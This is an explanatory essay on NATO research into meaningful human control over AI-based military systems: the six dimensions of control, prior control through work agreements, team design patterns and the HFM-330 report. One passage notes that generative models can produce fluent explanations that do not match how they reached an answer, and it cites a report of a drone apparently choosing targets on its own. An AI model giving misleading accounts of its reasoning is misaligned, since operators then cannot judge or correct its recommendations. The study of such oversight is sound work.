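1. Meaningful human control, which is human influence over an AI-based system that is informed and timely enough to preserve responsibility for its effects. An operator who has two seconds to veto a drone's choice, and no idea why the drone made it, does not have this kind of control.
2. Team design patterns, whose usefulness the group had not yet established.
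3. Continuous trust calibration, which means matching the operator's reliance on a system to its reliability throughout a mission. Software that recognises trucks well at noon may do badly at dusk, so the right amount of trust can change within one flight.
4. Wider coverage of team structures. One operator with several vehicles is only one arrangement. A base might have three operators who share a pool of drones and change shifts while the drones are in the air.
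5. Explainable AI, a set of methods for making a system's outputs understandable to people. NASA's flight planner could show its reasoning fairly easily because it ranked airports by explicit factors. A neural network that picks out a suspicious truck has no such list to show.
6. Learning between humans and machines. This goes beyond IMPACT's "instructor and student" pattern, because operators also learn about the machine, including when to leave it alone.

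Some of these goals conflict. If the software keeps learning after it enters service, operators' experience of it and any test results go out of date. Operators then need to recalibrate their trust when they have the least evidence to base it on. Explanations might help, since they let an operator judge a recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the system's past record.

### A term from arms control

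Boardman and McNeish note in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that Article 36, a British campaign organisation, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". By 2013 it was using the phrase to argue against weapons that would attack without such control. In May 2014, two weeks after HFM-247 first met in Paris, governments held their first United Nations expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. NATO's own workshop on meaningful human control, HFM-322, met in Berlin in October 2021 and published its results in June 2023. The workshop traced the concept to the UN weapons talks of 2016.

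HFM-247 was therefore asking human factors researchers to work on a problem that campaigners and diplomats had already named but not managed to define. Boardman and McNeish list alternative terms, which combine words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "substantive" with words such as "supervision", "judgment" and "involvement". The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik has objected that the term is too ambiguous, and too lacking in unifying theory, to be a good tool for making policy or law. Human factors researchers could at least study what a person needs to control a machine, and whether a particular control station provides it.

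### Six dimensions of control

NATO set up an exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, to work on this ambiguity. In an exploratory team, specialists meet briefly to consider whether a subject deserves a full research group. HFM-ET-178 described human control along six dimensions, and the table shows how they apply to the operator with four drones and a convoy.

| Dimension | Question about the operator |
|---|---|
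| Freedom of choice | Can the operator choose any available course of action, or only the two routes on the screen? |
| Ability to affect the system | Can the operator change what a drone does, either now or through limits set before take-off? |
| Time | Is there enough time to take in the information, decide and act? |
| Understanding of the situation | Does the operator know where the convoy and any civilians are? |
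| Understanding of the system | Does the operator know how good the drone's information is, and why the software recommends this route? |
| Ability to predict | Can the operator tell what the drone will do if the weather or the radio link gets worse? |

Each dimension is a matter of degree, so an operator may have plenty of time but little understanding. Improving one can also harm another. A fuller explanation helps the operator understand the system but can take time to read, though it did not slow Mercado's participants. The dimensions have no minimum values and no rule for combining them. A designer can use them to compare two control stations, but not to determine whether either gives the operator enough control.

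Michael Boardman and his colleague Fiona Butcher had separated two reasons for wanting human control. "Meaningful" control serves legal and ethical obligations, while "effective" control serves the system's performance. The two usually go together, because an operator who understands the situation is likely to make more lawful and more useful decisions. They can conflict when a ship defends itself against missiles. The crew may have the best chance of surviving if the software fires without waiting for them, but they still have an obligation not to shoot down an airliner. They might meet that obligation by deciding in advance where and when the software may fire.

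Another risk is that a person is in the system mainly to satisfy a policy. Boardman and McNeish describe how the UN talks have come to discuss "nominal human control", in which the operator has a button to press but too little time, understanding or power to affect what happens. Such a person may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

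### HFM-330 and control before the event

The task group HFM-330 began in 2020 and built on the six dimensions. In its working description, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, immediately or later. This covers both the operator at the screen and the engineer who put a limit in the software two years earlier. The description doesn't mention law or responsibility, so a commander could have full control in this sense and use it unlawfully.

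Much of the group's work dealt with cases in which supervision during the mission is impossible. Boardman and McNeish, who drew on that work, write that an enemy may cut communications, a threat may arrive faster than a person can respond, there may be more vehicles than the available people can supervise, or the system or its information may be too complex for a person to process. The only human control left may then be what people decided beforehand. Boardman and McNeish mention "advance control directives", "social contracts" and "work agreements" as forms of such control that others have proposed.

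Work agreements in this sense closely resemble the working agreements in IMPACT and the policies that HFM-247's British members studied. But the earlier agreements mainly set which tasks the software could take on and when it needed human approval. Prior control also has to cover moral and legal contingencies. For example, if an agreement lets the software send a drone after a suspicious truck, someone must also have decided what the drone should do if the truck stops beside a school while the radio link is down.

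Some of this can be done outside the software. A commander can restrict the drones to one stretch of road for two hours, or decide not to use them in a crowded town. Such decisions require a good understanding of the operation, but the operator doesn't have to follow the software's reasoning minute by minute.

Boardman and McNeish extend the argument to the whole life of a system. They favour a framework by Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, which divides control into governance, socio-technical and technical layers, each split into the periods before, during and after deployment. In the governance layer, legal review of a new weapon takes place before deployment, and rules of engagement apply during it. In the socio-technical layer, people train before deployment, record who is responsible for the system's effects during it, and investigate critical incidents afterwards.

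Function allocation, the decision about who does what, was HFM-247's main subject, but in this scheme it is one entry in the socio-technical layer and comes before deployment. HFM-247 had wanted operators and software to revise that decision during the mission. The scheme's wider view is probably right about where control can fail, because if a commander sends the wrong system, the operator can't fix the problem by dividing the work differently. However, it spreads control over so many people that each could reasonably believe someone else was in charge of the result, so Boardman and McNeish ask for clear lines of accountability.

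### What HFM-330 concluded

HFM-330's final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group identified 17 potential methods for keeping meaningful human control, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. The group found no universal solution. It stressed human-centred design that involves the various stakeholders from the early stages.

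To connect the methods, HFM-330 introduced a "holistic bowtie model" of control at the level of individuals, systems, organisations and societies. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* adds that the model extends to larger systems such as Earth and space. That scope helps designers avoid leaving out anything important, but a team with six months to design a control station will want to know which three or four methods to use first. The group hoped its methods would form a basis for further research into practical solutions, so they are best understood as candidates, much like HFM-247's patterns.

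The report's introduction sorts AI into three generations: planning, search and control algorithms; deep learning; and generative AI. Distributed AI has its own heading. The group thus treated generative AI as one of the forms of AI to which it applied the idea of human control, rather than as a separate problem with its own definition.

Most of the software in HFM-247's traceable projects resembles the first generation, so a designer can display the actual factors behind a recommendation. A generative model can write a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it produced the answer, so a transparency display that worked for NASA's planner could mislead an operator using a generative model. These models are also harder to predict, because small changes in wording can change their output. Boardman and McNeish cite a critical review by Andreas Tsamados and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who found supervisory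 control inadequate for complex interactions between people and AI, especially with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI. The six dimensions still apply, but an operator would probably do worse on at least two of them: understanding the system and predicting what it will do.

### Information warfare

The HFM-377 symposium applied the concept of meaningful human control to information warfare, where the aim is to influence what people know and believe, or to stop an opponent from doing so. Control is difficult here partly because an officer can check one message before it goes out but can't read ten thousand variations in an afternoon. The effects are also hard to observe and nearly impossible to reverse. If software spreads a false claim by mistake, a correction may not reach the people who believed it.

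An opponent can also directly attack the operator's understanding of the situation. The six dimensions assume that better information gives a person more control, but in information warfare an opponent may be supplying the information to weaken that control. The exploratory team partly allowed for this, since its prediction dimension covers the effects of the information environment as well as the physical one.

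In its summary of the symposium, NATO STO called for research on the complexities of human-AI interaction and for robust ways to evaluate meaningful human control. It also wanted industry, researchers and governments to develop frameworks and funding schemes together, and it warned against human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)". HFM-247's British members had worked on a related evaluation problem, measuring team effectiveness, years before. Without a way to measure human control, a ministry cannot properly check whether a system it is buying provides it.

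### Team design patterns after HFM-247

The work on patterns continued mainly at TNO in the Netherlands. Mark Neerincx, who had presented on patterns to HFM-247 in 2015, co-wrote a 2018 paper with his colleague Jurriaan van Diggelen, the lead author, that proposed team design patterns as a way to develop human-agent teamwork. A year later, van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson published a graphical language for such patterns. Johnson had earlier objected to designing teams by allocating tasks, and the new language partly addressed his objection. It distinguishes direct work, which advances the team's goal, from indirect work, which helps the team function.

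In the convoy example, searching the road is direct work, while watching the software for mistakes and briefing a colleague who is about to take over are indirect work. A chart that only assigns tasks might show the operator as idle while the software searches. A team design pattern can show that the operator is standing by, which takes attention and limits what else they can do. The pictures are simple enough for a pilot and a programmer to discuss, but because they are simple, they can't record everything each of them needs to know.

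Van Diggelen later chaired several NATO groups on meaningful human control, and he and his colleagues combined that subject with human-autonomy teaming. A summary of their work from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute begins with a 2021 UN report suggesting that a drone in Libya's civil war may have chosen its targets entirely on its own. The researchers argued that a principle of human control would be effective only with more detailed standards for analysis, design and evaluation. They used team design patterns to describe broad options for keeping control, and tried some of their methods on an imagined search and rescue task with soldiers and robots.

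This is a sensible use for patterns because they can be more specific than "keep a human in control", which gives a designer very little guidance on what to build. A pattern can specify that the robot searches alone but must stop and call a soldier when it finds an injured person. People can then debate whether the soldier would have enough time and information.

By 2026 researchers had extended this work to naval operations, where domain experts assessed three patterns. Van Tuijn and colleagues added levels of automation, which gave designers a finer way to vary a pattern. Naval experts can tell whether a pattern describes a crew they recognise and whether it would give one officer too much to do during an attack. But their judgement, like the earlier ratings of military value, can't show that a crew organised this way would detect threats sooner or make fewer mistakes.

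The wider field still sees team design patterns as needing development. Verhagen (2025) criticises research on human-machine teaming for having many methods but no central documentation, and for being disconnected from real-world applications. Verhagen's proposed remedies include shared taxonomies, modular testbeds and team design patterns. A decade earlier, HFM-247 had hoped that patterns would solve much the same problem.

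### Influence or a common source?

Explicit citation would be the strongest evidence that HFM-247 shaped later work, and the HFM-300 symposium has that kind of documented link. On meaningful human control, however, Boardman and McNeish start their account of NATO's research with HFM-ET-178, and they mention work agreements without crediting anyone for them. HFM-322 looked back to the United Nations. Both would probably have mentioned HFM-247's recommendation at these points if they had seen it as the origin of their work.

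The people involved in both efforts are a better explanation for whatever did carry over. Draper, Shively, Rogier Woltjer of Sweden and Christopher Miller, an American researcher who helped develop the idea of delegating through plays, all link HFM-247 to the later work. Axel Schulte, who co-edited the 2021 journal special issue on teaming in military contexts, is a similar link. People who have spent four years on a problem take with them its vocabulary and a sense of which ideas failed. However, few laboratories in NATO countries do this research, so the same names would probably recur even if nobody had read HFM-247's final report.

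Neerincx brought ideas about patterns to HFM-247 and then developed them with van Diggelen, who later led NATO's work on human control. The Dutch research organisation TNO could therefore have influenced both HFM-247 and its successors without the final report having much influence. The group may still have helped by giving Neerincx applications to think about and critics from other countries.

For the other recommendations, a similar subject in later work is weak evidence of HFM-247's influence. The American defence research agency DARPA started a large programme on explainable AI in 2017, before HFM-247 finished. In October 2021, NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI that include explainability and traceability, and HFM-330 related its work to those principles. A NATO researcher who took up explainable AI after that had an official reason to do so, whether or not they had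 heard of HFM-247. Trust calibration is an even older subject, since psychologists were writing about appropriate reliance on automation in the 1990s.
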